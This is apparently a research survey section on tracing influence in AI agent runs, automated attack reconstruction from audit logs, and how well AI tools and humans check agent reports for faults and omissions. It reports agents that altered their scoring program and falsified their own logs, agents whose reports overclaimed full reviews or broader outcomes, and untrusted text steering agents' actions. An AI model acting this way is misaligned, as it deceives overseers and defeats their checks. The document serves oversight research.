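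Security researchers often care less about the exact source of an output than about whether untrusted or secret data could have reached it. They attach labels to data that follow it as it moves, much like MORSE's integrity tags. In an agent, a single untrusted email can cause the whole context to be labeled untrusted. Fides would then block consequential actions, such as sending an email to an outside address, even if the untrusted text had nothing to do with them.

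The position paper calls the result "label explosion", in which every piece of data eventually carries every label. It suggests three directions for research:

- replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each source
- removing or changing an input and measuring how the agent's actions change
- studying the model's internal workings to follow information through them

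Researchers also have to decide how finely to label a model's context. They can label it, for example, by message, by the sender's role, or by the website a text came from. Smaller pieces identify sources more precisely, but the model still mixes them when it produces an output.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines finished runs for signs that untrusted data influenced a sensitive action. It first looks for exact copies, overlapping text and passages with similar meanings. If it finds none, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if the untrusted text had been replaced with something neutral. It also saves labels with items in memory, so it can connect a document stored in one session to a report written several days later.

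They compared NeuroTaint with Fides in 400 scenarios, half of which involved such influence.

| System | Cases of influence found, out of 200 | False alarms, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fides | 108 | 106 |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |

Most of Fides's false alarms came from treating a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as strong evidence of influence. But the comparison probably exaggerates NeuroTaint's advantage, because the researchers designed the scenarios around the kinds of influence their tool is built to detect, whereas Fides is meant to block unsafe actions. Fides raised no alarms in 4 of the 20 agent frameworks they tested, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect how it was set up.

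NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases that required working out what the agent would otherwise have done. It uses a model to predict this and does not run the agent again. The scenarios' labels also describe what was supposed to happen. When Cai and colleagues used a stronger model to run the agents, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5 to 54.7 percent, partly because the stronger model stopped some attacks before they reached the sensitive action.

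Methods that rank events by rarity or let suspicion fade over time may transfer less well to agent runs. MORSE lets suspicion fade within seconds, whereas an instruction in an agent's memory can take effect days later. Ranking by rarity could also make many harmless runs look unusual, since agents write many tool calls in free text and may order their steps differently each time.

### Estimating which items mattered

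The most direct way to find out whether an item mattered is to remove it and see what changes. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies a version of this called leave-one-out attribution. If φ is the log-probability that the model would produce its original output, the effect of item *i* is

φ(all items) − φ(all items except *i*).

A large positive value means that removing the item makes the output much less likely. Faster methods estimate these effects without testing every item, but according to the paper, they can fail when items interact. The paper presents an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee on the accuracy of its predictions.

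Even exact leave-one-out values can miss a cause. Suppose two notes in the purchasing example both say that the supplier needs no competing quotes. Removing only one would barely lower the chance of approval, so each would appear unimportant, but removing both would reverse the decision.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead reveal the agent's history one item at a time and measure how much each new item raises the log-probability of the action. They then test individual sentences within the most influential items. In one example, a customer asks about a delayed shipment and the agent issues a refund. The method attributes this action to a memory of past refunds that had earned high scores. If the history contained two identical notes, the method would probably give most of the credit to the first. The researchers tested it on only eight runs, which they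 constructed themselves.

The right source also depends on the question. In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that cancels a flight. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why it canceled, while the customer's original request explains which reservation number it used. Their benchmark has 1,396 such questions, each with one marked source.

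The method uses small language models to rank the items in an agent's history. The table compares it with leave-one-out and with ContextCite, which estimates effects by removing different combinations of items. The ranges cover three small models.

| Method | Correct source ranked first | Correct source in the top five | Model runs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 32–45% | 56–68% | About 41 |
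| ContextCite | 37–42% | 59–64% | 64 |
| Liu and colleagues | 38–57% | 81–87% | 2, plus one backward pass |

A backward pass calculates how sensitive the model's output is to each part of its input. Liu and colleagues also combined the three small models' rankings and used another model to settle disagreements. The combined system identified the correct source for 64.5 percent of questions, compared with 60.4 percent for the best method based on a leading commercial model.

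A list of five candidates may be more useful than a single answer. Leave-one-out needs about one run per item, so these histories probably contained around 40 items. Narrowing 40 items to five would save an investigator considerable work, though the list would omit the correct source in roughly one case in six.

These scores measure agreement with sources marked in the visible history, not whether removing those sources would have changed the agent's behavior. The tests also used small models instead of the one that made the decisions, so the table may understate how well leave-one-out works with the original model. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to remove the highest-ranked items and measure how far the probability of the original response falls.

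*TRACER* (2026) goes further by running the agent again. It predicts how shortening each tool's output in the context will affect the agent's later performance, then checks the predictions by restarting the agent from a saved point, once with the shortened output and once with the full output. The predictions identified 82 percent of the tools whose measured effects ranked in the top three, and their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.66. This is good evidence that a method can estimate influence without testing every item, but it concerns overall performance, not the reason for a particular action.

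Replaying a whole graph would take at least one run per possible edge. An investigator can use fewer runs by following the trace backward. In the purchasing example, the order had two items in its context and the approval had three, so an investigator checking them one at a time would find the supplier note after at most five tests. Each test might need several runs, since a model can give different outputs for the same input. The company would also need to have saved the contexts and still have access to the same version of the model.

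## How well AI tools read and summarize traces

Replaying a run can show which item changed a decision, but someone first has to read enough of the trace to know which decision to replay. A language model can do this reading and describe what it finds in ordinary prose, but it may leave out relevant events (omissions) or report events that did not occur (fabrications).

Some people want an AI tool to find the cause of a known fault, such as the download behind an alert. Others want it to find unreported faults or give a complete account of the run. Researchers have mostly tested how well tools find the causes of known faults. A tool can do well on those tests and still miss an unreported fault or leave out much of what happened.

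### From a graph to a written report

*OCR-APT* (Aly, Mansour and Youssef, 2025) describes a system that turns audit logs into written reports on attacks without needing an initial alert. A detector trained on a machine's normal activity flags unusual nodes, and software joins them into small graphs. The software then writes each graph as a list of sentences in time order and passes the list to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

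The model works in several steps, and errors can enter at each one. It first lists indicators of compromise, the files, programs and network addresses that reveal an attack. It then writes a report on each small graph and merges these reports into one. Finally, it picks the most important address, process and file. The software fetches the flagged activity around each so that the model can extend the report.

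| Step | Possible omission | Possible fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Building the graph | The software fails to read some names from the log | An attacker plants misleading text in a command |
| Selecting part of the graph | The detector passes over attack files that stay inactive | One small graph mixes two unrelated attacks |
| Listing indicators | The model overlooks a file or address | The model invents one |
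| Fetching more of the graph | The software looks only around three items | Harmless activity nearby becomes part of the story |
| Writing the report | The merged report loses a detail | The model gives ordinary activity a malicious meaning |

Aly and colleagues first asked the model for the whole report in a single prompt. The reports named programs, such as "malicious.exe" and "vulnerable_service.exe", that did not exist in the graph. The final system therefore deletes any indicator that does not appear in the text the model received.

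The step that fetches more of the graph can find what the detector missed. On one machine, the detector missed a malicious file that had arrived with a text editor update. The model found the file by examining the activity around another indicator.

However, checking names cannot catch a false account of what a real program did. In *Know the Normal, Track the Attack*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) found that the reports published by Aly and colleagues described ordinary maintenance as an attack. The reports treated vmstat and lsof, two standard monitoring programs, as reconnaissance tools, and described a routine package backup as "fileless execution, privilege escalation, and persistence".

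### How much of an attack the reports recover

Aly and colleagues compared their system's reports with official descriptions of staged attacks on six machines. The reports included 42 of the 57 known indicators and covered 28 of the 37 attack stages, such as the initial break-in or the theft of data. With Llama 3 8B, an open model small enough to run on a local machine, the reports included 36 indicators and covered 26 stages.

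A report can cover a stage of an attack and still put the wrong evidence in it. On a FreeBSD machine called CADETS, the reports covered five of the six stages and named 11 of the 16 indicators, but Zheng and colleagues found that only three of those indicators were in the right stage. Someone relying on the reports would have known most of the files and addresses involved but had a poor idea of what the attacker did with them.

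Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to missing context. The model had no record of what was normal on the machine, and it assessed each piece of evidence without access to the investigation's earlier findings. Their system, ANCHOR, compares the activity around each process with records of the machine's normal behavior and with notes on the attack so far. Only activity that the model labels highly suspicious goes into the notes and the report. This keeps weak guesses from influencing later judgments, but activity wrongly labeled highly suspicious would still influence them.

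They tested ANCHOR on data from two rounds of DARPA's attack exercises.

| Machine and year | Known indicators | Named in the report | Named and put in the right stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, 2018 | 16 | 14 | 6 |
| FreeBSD, 2019 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| Linux, 2018 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Linux, 2019 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Android, 2018 | 14 | 3 | 2 |
| Android, 2019 | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 84 | 54 | 31 |

Overall, ANCHOR named 64 percent of the indicators and put 37 percent in the right stage. It did worst on Android, where many indicators were short-lived app files and the logs contained little normal behavior for the model to compare them with.

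The added context seems to explain much of the improvement over OCR-APT. When both systems used GPT-4o-mini on the 2018 FreeBSD data, ANCHOR named 14 indicators and OCR-APT named 11. Without the added context, ANCHOR named seven and put two in the right stage. Records of normal interactions between programs produced the largest single gain in indicators named.

This context makes ANCHOR more expensive. Analyzing one day of the 2018 logs cost $0.67 for FreeBSD and $1.31 for Linux, compared with less than a cent for OCR-APT. At those rates, a company with 10,000 machines would pay roughly $6,700 to $13,100 a day.

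These scores do not penalize false statements, so a report that named every indicator could get full marks even if it also listed a hundred harmless programs as malicious. Zheng and colleagues followed five of the harmless activities that OCR-APT had misreported and found that none reached ANCHOR's final report, but five examples are too few to estimate how often ANCHOR makes such mistakes. The attack descriptions have also been public for years, so they may have been in the models' training data. Aly and colleagues think memorization was not decisive, because a model as small as Llama 3 8B also did well.

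*CyberClear* (2026) describes a system that checks an attack reconstruction for false statements by trying out its steps. One agent reconstructs the attack from logs, another tries to carry out the steps in a real environment, and a third uses the results to judge the reconstruction. A step that fails to run is doubtful, and even one that runs shows only that the attacker could have taken it.

### A system in daily use

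Li and colleagues built SherAgent for the internet company whose alerts they had studied. It starts from an alert and searches for the attacker's entry point. A language model fills in query templates, and the software runs the queries. The model keeps up to three promising events from each query's results, then chooses which to investigate next. If a query finds nothing useful, the model broadens it.

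When a record is missing, SherAgent can join two events with an edge marked "potential correlation", which lets it cross gaps that stop ordinary backward tracing. The edge is an inference, so if it were wrong and the final report presented it as fact, the report would contain a fabrication.

The company's existing investigation tool used a language model with less guidance. It reported a high success rate, but when Li and colleagues checked its results in January 2026, they confirmed only 64.7 percent of them. They attribute the difference mainly to reports that were plausible but factually wrong.

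They then compared several systems on 175 alerts whose cause was in the logs and 25 that nobody could solve from the logs. They ran the two systems based on language-model queries three times.

| System | Correct way in found, of 175 | False successes, of 25 unsolvable alerts |
|---|---|---|
| DepImpact | 50 | 8 |
| OCR-APT | 39 | 25 |
| The company's earlier tool | 102–115 | 17–22 |
| SherAgent | 160–163 | 2–3 |

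The researchers chose the unsolvable alerts because the earlier tool had reported success on them, so that tool's score on these alerts exaggerates how often it gives an unsupported answer. SherAgent's score is more informative because it shows that the system usually reports failure when the evidence runs out. SherAgent's three runs gave the same result for 88.5 percent of the alerts.

SherAgent has since processed 53,849 alerts for the company. Staff checked ten investigations a day, 980 in all, and found that more than 96 percent had succeeded. If that rate holds for the rest, up to about 2,150 investigations failed or gave a wrong answer. Each investigation takes about three minutes and costs about $0.10.

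The researchers attributed 61.8 percent of incorrect results to logs that the company had already deleted, 33.8 percent to irrelevant events that obscured the right path, and 3.6 percent to unfounded judgments by the model. These figures cover only the search for how the attacker got in. The test did not check whether the rest of each report was accurate or complete.

### Tools for agent transcripts

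A single AI agent's transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*. The post introduces Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce that helps developers find broken tasks and unexpected behavior in collections of transcripts.

Transluce's *Docent Agent* describes a tool that combines queries about the runs with a model's reading of individual transcripts, then produces a report that cites the runs behind each claim. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a common type of search in which a model reads each transcript separately to answer a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers.

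The model's findings depend on the question it is given, so a developer who asks about missing files may learn nothing about a leaked password. A model that reads each transcript separately could also miss a fault that involves several runs, as when OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared package service.

Some analysts have one model shorten a transcript before another judges it. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), GPT-4o summarized the agent's actions in long transcripts but kept the code changes in full. GPT-5 then estimated how long a person would have needed to do the successful work without AI. GPT-5 had no access to anything GPT-4o left out. The instructions defined failed tasks as work the user had explicitly disapproved of, so a failure the user never noticed could count as a success.

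No published experiment appears to have tested whether people reach correct answers sooner with Docent. Li and colleagues surveyed ten security practitioners who check SherAgent's results as part of their jobs. Half said that it saved them more than ten minutes per investigation, and the group rated its reports 4.3 out of 5 on average for accuracy and clarity. These are informed opinions, but nobody timed the practitioners or compared their conclusions with those of people working without the tool.

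### Finding the faulty step

Two benchmarks from 2025 test whether a model can find where an agent's run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, *Who&When*. It contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, labeled with the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive error occurred. The best method identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time but the right step only 14.2 percent of the time. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

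*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) instead asks a model to find every error in a trace. Its benchmark has 148 traces, some from a team of agents answering research questions and the rest from a single agent repairing software. Four people with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors, recording the type of each and the span where it occurred. A span is one unit of activity, such as a model call or tool call. Each trace took 30 to 40 minutes to mark, so one pass through all 148 would take 74 to 99 hours.

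The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the type and the location of 18.3 percent of errors in the research traces and 5.0 percent in the software traces. Three of the eight models could not process the software traces because these averaged more than 600,000 tokens and exceeded the models' context windows.

Models that could read the longer traces also scored lower on them. The correlation between trace length and location accuracy was −0.38, so length accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in accuracy.

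In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. They also had GPT-5.4 judge one span at a time, and added separate checks on the whole run. Each percentage in the table is the share of a system's reported errors that matched a human label.

| System | Right location, research | Right location, software | Right location and type, research | Right location and type, software |
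|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 54.6% | 23.8% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 25.9% | 7.2% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 33.6% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 29.2% | 7.0% | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 82.3% | 86.0% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The newer models did no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro when they read a whole trace at once, and 23 to 29 percent of the software traces were still too long for them. Reading span by span made a much larger difference than changing the model. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, a company that sells evaluation tools, so an independent replication would be valuable. Comparing the two GPT-5.4 rows is still informative because the model is the same in both.

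Judging each span separately can miss a fault that is visible only across the run, such as repeating a search that has already failed. In one trace where people had marked four errors, checks on individual spans found two, checks on the whole run found three, and together they found all four.

A tool can flag the right span and still explain it badly. In the same trace, the agent had to find two numbers in a YouTube video and made them up. The check on the whole run marked the answer as fabricated. The check on the final span gave it a low score, but with a written explanation that the answer "correctly represents" the numbers, which would mislead anyone who read only the explanation.

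The human labels have faults too. Madvil and colleagues found a trace in which the agent kept making the same malformed tool call. The annotators placed the error in the tool's span for two steps and in the model's span for the next two. A system that consistently chose either span would lose marks for an arbitrary difference.

### Comparing scores with simple guesses

Scores for locating errors mean little without a guessing baseline for comparison. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), which covers AI systems doing scientific work, 68.1 percent of first errors occurred at the first tool call. Always guessing that call would therefore score 68.1 percent, compared with about 7 percent for a random guess. This concentration of errors at the first call may partly reflect the agents' setup.

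Guessing by position works poorly on TRAIL, where errors are more spread out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 143 of the traces, each with one step as the correct answer. The model received each step's name, status and attributes. It never chose the correct step, but came within two steps of it in 18 percent of traces. Always choosing the middle step was right for 10 percent of the research traces and 3 percent of the software traces. On TRAIL, simple guesses also did better than the text-based method that had come closest to beating them on *Who&When*.

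A system that can report several errors per trace is more likely to get at least one right. Deshpande and colleagues found errors in 575 of TRAIL's 1,987 spans, so flagging spans at random would be right about 29 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 was right about as often when it read whole research traces. The comparison is rough because *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* counts about 32 spans per trace, while Deshpande and colleagues' total works out to 13 per trace.

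### Unreported faults and complete accounts

*Who&When* and SherAgent's test both measure how well a model finds a fault already known to exist, since every task in *Who&When* failed and each SherAgent case begins with an alert. TRAIL comes closer to testing whether a model notices unreported faults, because it includes successful runs and requires models to report every error. But the models that read whole traces chose from a fixed list of error types, so their scores do not show whether they would recognize a new kind of fault. Only four of TRAIL's 148 traces contain no marked errors, which is too few to measure how often a model reports errors in a sound run.

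OCR-APT and ANCHOR also have to detect attacks without an alert. ANCHOR's detector divided the logs into 15-minute periods. In five of the six datasets, it selected every period that contained part of an attack. It also selected up to 13 harmless periods per dataset, which the language model then had to dismiss. These results concern intrusions that depart from a machine's normal behavior, so they are weak evidence about detecting an agent that uses its ordinary tools to do the wrong thing.

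Whether AI tools find every error in a trace has been tested less. The main location scores for TRAIL in 2026 measure the share of a system's reported errors that were real, so a system could score 100 percent by reporting one real error per trace and missing the rest. *CodeTracer* (2026) also measures the share of wrong steps in a coding agent's run that a model finds. Claude Sonnet 4, working without added tools, found 15.8 percent of them, and 16.6 percent of the steps it flagged were actually wrong. On the hardest runs, it found 12.8 percent. Sonnet 4 was an older model by then, and a newer one might do better.

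A report can list every fault or indicator and still leave out part of what happened. On the 2018 Linux data, ANCHOR named all seven known indicators, although three of the ten periods that contained attack activity never reached the language model. Two of those three periods included a renewed break-in and the installation of more malicious programs. The list was still complete because each indicator also appeared in a period that reached the model.

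Wang and colleagues point out that different runs can produce the same set of links between claims and supporting evidence. A summary could therefore have a source for every statement and still leave out how the run unfolded, and checking the sources would not reveal the omission.

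## Whether people must rely on AI tools, and how they can check them

A reader who cannot tell what a summary leaves out could avoid the problem by reading the run itself. The argument that people have to rely on AI tools instead has four premises:

1. The provenance graph of a long run takes more time to read than people have.
2. Mechanical reduction can shrink the graph but cannot decide which events are relevant.
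3. Someone therefore has to judge relevance by reading the content of a very large number of events.
4. Only AI can read that much.

Each premise holds for some investigations and fails for others.

### Testing the argument

Many agent runs are short enough for a person to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) studied 5,115 agent sessions with a median of 59 actions. At ten seconds per action, a person could read a typical session in about ten minutes. Reading 5,115 sessions of that length would take about 838 hours, so a company that ran that many every day would need about 105 people reading eight hours a day. It would probably need more, since a single action can return pages of output.

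Answering a narrow question takes much less reading, because an investigator can query the log and open only the matching events. But someone who wants to know whether anything went wrong doesn't yet know what to search for.

Conventional algorithms can find relevant events if people can specify in advance what makes an event relevant. NoDoze, for instance, relies on rarity. Changes in meaning are harder to specify. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a test by altering documented behaviors in software projects while keeping each project's existing tests passing. One example replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, which changes what an evaluation score measures. Someone has to compare the code with its documentation to notice this change.

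Teams of people can do such reading. Lawyers and medical researchers already search huge collections through technology-assisted review, in which people label documents as relevant or irrelevant and software uses the labels to suggest what to read next. The obstacles are mostly cost and speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that paying for effective oversight can undermine the reason for using agents. SherAgent, by comparison, investigates an alert for about ten cents.

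A model that is cheap to run may still read records poorly. Sun and colleagues also gave eight models the records of 100 real coding sessions, each cut off before the user objected to something the agent had decided. The models had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. They scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when fixed rules had first organized the evidence into a graph. The case for relying on AI tools is therefore strongest for open-ended questions about many runs, but those are also the questions where the tools can miss the most.

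### Short records of decisions

An organization can reduce how much people have to read by designing its agents to leave short decision records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes one format, in which the agent records what it intended, observed and concluded at each step. The final verdict lists the steps that support it and the explanations the agent rejected.

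In their example, an agent investigates a failed database connection. In step 1 it rules out a fault in the network's naming system, and in step 2 it finds that one of three machines has stopped accepting connections. It concludes that a memory shortage on that machine caused the failure, and cites steps 2 to 4. A person can check this conclusion by reading four short entries.

The agent writes these entries itself, so they could be wrong. Vispute and Kadam therefore add three separate recorders, for tool messages, typed commands and file changes, whose logs the agent cannot alter. Software compares these logs with the agent's entries and flags actions that appear in only one. It can also detect when an agent reports searching in Montreal but its tool call specified Ashburn. The comparison verifies what the agent did but not why. Vispute and Kadam have planned an evaluation but have not yet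 reported results.

For some decisions, software can derive the reasons along with the result. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A logic solver works out the answer, the assumptions behind it and the conditions that would reverse it. A clinician can change an assumption and rerun the decision. This method suits decisions that people can express as formal rules, which excludes much of what agents do.

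A well-organized record can still describe a bad decision. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes another format, warns that its scores measure whether a record follows the format's rules, not whether the reasoning is good.

Records can also cover people. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging human approvals and overrides alongside the agent's inputs and actions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes recording who acted on a model's output, who could have overruled it and what happened next. These entries are short enough to read without AI, and they identify the human principal accountable for the result.

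A summary cannot restore information that was never recorded. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026, agents under evaluation altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An AI tool that read only those logs could produce a false account and cite a log entry for every statement. Giving the tool a better model would not solve this problem, but a recorder outside the agents' control might.

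### Finding an explanation and believing it

People who need AI to find an explanation can still check it without trusting the AI. In the purchasing example, suppose a model identifies the note about competing quotes as a cause of the approval. The manager can read the note and replay the decision without it. If removing the note reliably changes the outcome, the manager has evidence from the record and the test, and has relied on the model only to find the note.

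If the report also says that nothing else important happened, that statement is harder to check because there is no record the manager can open to confirm it.

| Statement in a report | How a person can check it |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted a file at 14:02 | Open the record of the deletion |
| The note changed the decision | Rerun the decision with and without the note |
| The agent contacted no outside address | Query a complete log for outside addresses |
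| Nothing else important happened | Read the rest of the run |

A person can confirm that something did not happen if a query can define it exactly and the log is complete. The claim that nothing else important happened is harder to confirm because "important" has no exact definition. A person would have to read the whole log to confirm it, though a single event could disprove it.

A summary has to leave some things out to be useful. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the agents' reports contained a median of four claims and referred to only 9.4 percent of the actions. Most of the omitted actions may not have mattered, but a reader could not tell from the report whether they did.

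An agent's report can mislead by omission. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 percent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. Comparing the required files with the files the agent opened would reveal these gaps without any AI.

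The reader also has to check both that the cited evidence exists and that it supports the whole claim. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that reports often cite a real action but claim a broader outcome than it established. For instance, a report may say that several functions work but cite a passing test that covers only one of them.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people make these checks. In one task, an agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six users in those attempts noticed.

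The researchers then built an interface that listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used this interface and the ordinary one to judge whether an agent's answers were correct.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
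| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few participants, the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much. The rise in misplaced confidence was larger relative to the variation between answers, but still uncertain. One participant doubted that the agent's search was complete, saying, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

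### LEDGER: from claims to evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that links an agent's claims to the work behind them. The tool runs alongside a coding agent and uses fixed rules to copy the session's messages, tool calls and results. A second AI agent groups these records into units of work and larger phases, and adds edges with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reader can start from a claim in the final answer, follow the edges to a file or chart, and open the original record of how the agent made it.

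Kim and colleagues demonstrate LEDGER on two sessions. In one, an agent analyzed air-quality data, and the graph linked its report to the charts and tables, the script that made them, and an earlier version of the script that had failed. In the other, an agent added a function to the programming library NetworkX. After its first tests passed, the agent checked how similar functions handled missing nodes, then added a safeguard and another test. Its final message mentioned one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behavior. These links help a reader notice when a claim goes beyond its evidence.

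Kim and colleagues demonstrated LEDGER but did not test whether it helps people reach correct conclusions, or how often its edges are right. They warn that the second agent's groups and edges can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong", so the interface keeps the original records available.

LEDGER is better suited to checking what a report includes than what it omits. If the final answer doesn't mention an important action, the reader has no claim to start from and must browse the phases. Grouping nodes into phases can also hide a rare event or create a false path, as in any summary graph.

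### Asking AI to look for omissions

A second model could compare a summary with the trace and look for gaps, but models seem to be poor at this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, then had a model assess both against the transcript. Counting ties as half, the model rated the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 percent of pairs when the error was an added or altered statement, and in 50 to 63 percent when it was an omission, depending on the instructions. Guessing would give 50 percent.

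In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did poorly at finding text removed from a document, and did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. One proposed explanation is that a model can attend to text but not to its absence.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The more sensitive of two versions still flagged only 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete notes.

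For a computer run, ordinary software could produce part of such a list, including every file changed, address contacted and payment made. It could then mark what a summary leaves out, for example by showing that the summary describes 14 of 15 changed files. The results on placeholders and fact lists suggest this would help, but they come from documents and medical notes, not traces.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of either kind.

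### How much a random sample can show

Another way to look for omissions is to read a random sample of the original records. If a share *p* of records is relevant, the chance that *n* random records include none of them is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, this must equal 0.05, so

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

If one record in 100,000 is relevant, someone has to read about 300,000 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of finding a relevant one. At ten seconds each, that takes about 833 hours. The factor of 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, as Cook (2010) explains in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*.

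If ten of a log's one million records are relevant, a random sample of about 259,000 records has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. A 95 percent chance of including all ten requires a sample of about 995,000 records, which is nearly the whole log.

The same rule limits what a sample with no relevant records can prove. Eypasch, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advises surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in *n* operations, its true rate could be as high as 3/*n*. Lawyers also sample the documents a review left unread. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents became popular because it estimates the share of relevant documents to within two percentage points. In a log of one million records, two percentage points is 20,000 records. Even if a sample of 2,399 records contained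 no relevant ones, by the 3/*n* rule the log could still contain as many as 1,250.

Sampling whole runs is a better way to find out how reliable a tool usually is. If a tool's summaries omit something important in 5 percent of runs, checking 59 random runs in full gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such summary. This would take 30 to 40 hours at the 30 to 40 minutes per trace that TRAIL's annotators needed. The sample would show how often the tool fails, but not whether the summary of a run outside the sample is complete.

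### Second opinions

If two tools each miss 10 percent of relevant events and their errors are independent, they jointly miss 1 percent. If they miss exactly the same events, they jointly miss 10 percent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the share that both tools get wrong is

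*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both error rates at 10 percent, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Relevant events missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.39 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

The two middle values come from tests of language models. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.25 when pairs of open models judged whether claims were true. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found 0.39 among nine models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Neither study used traces, so the correlation for missed events could be higher or lower.

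Kohli also calculated that the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent opinions. The formula is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of models and φ is their average correlation, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The correct answers were majority votes of 100 people, so some shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

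Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between the two from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A second model exposed only about 40 percent of the more accurate model's mistakes. Using more accurate models may not solve the problem either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors tend to be more strongly correlated.

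A person may offer a more independent opinion than another AI model would. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The person would need to look at the run before reading the AI's summary, or the summary could influence what they notice.

An investigator who uses several AI tools to look for omissions can keep every event that any tool flags, instead of only those that most tools flag. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions. The best single model was right on 90.5 percent, and at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Keeping every flagged event produces more false leads, but a person can check them.

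This approach cannot recover events that every tool misses. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 17 models failed on the same 5.2 percent of questions in a mathematics test, while every question in a science test had a correct answer from at least one of 52 models. The correlation between pairs of models does not show how often all of them fail together, so someone has to measure that on tasks with known answers.

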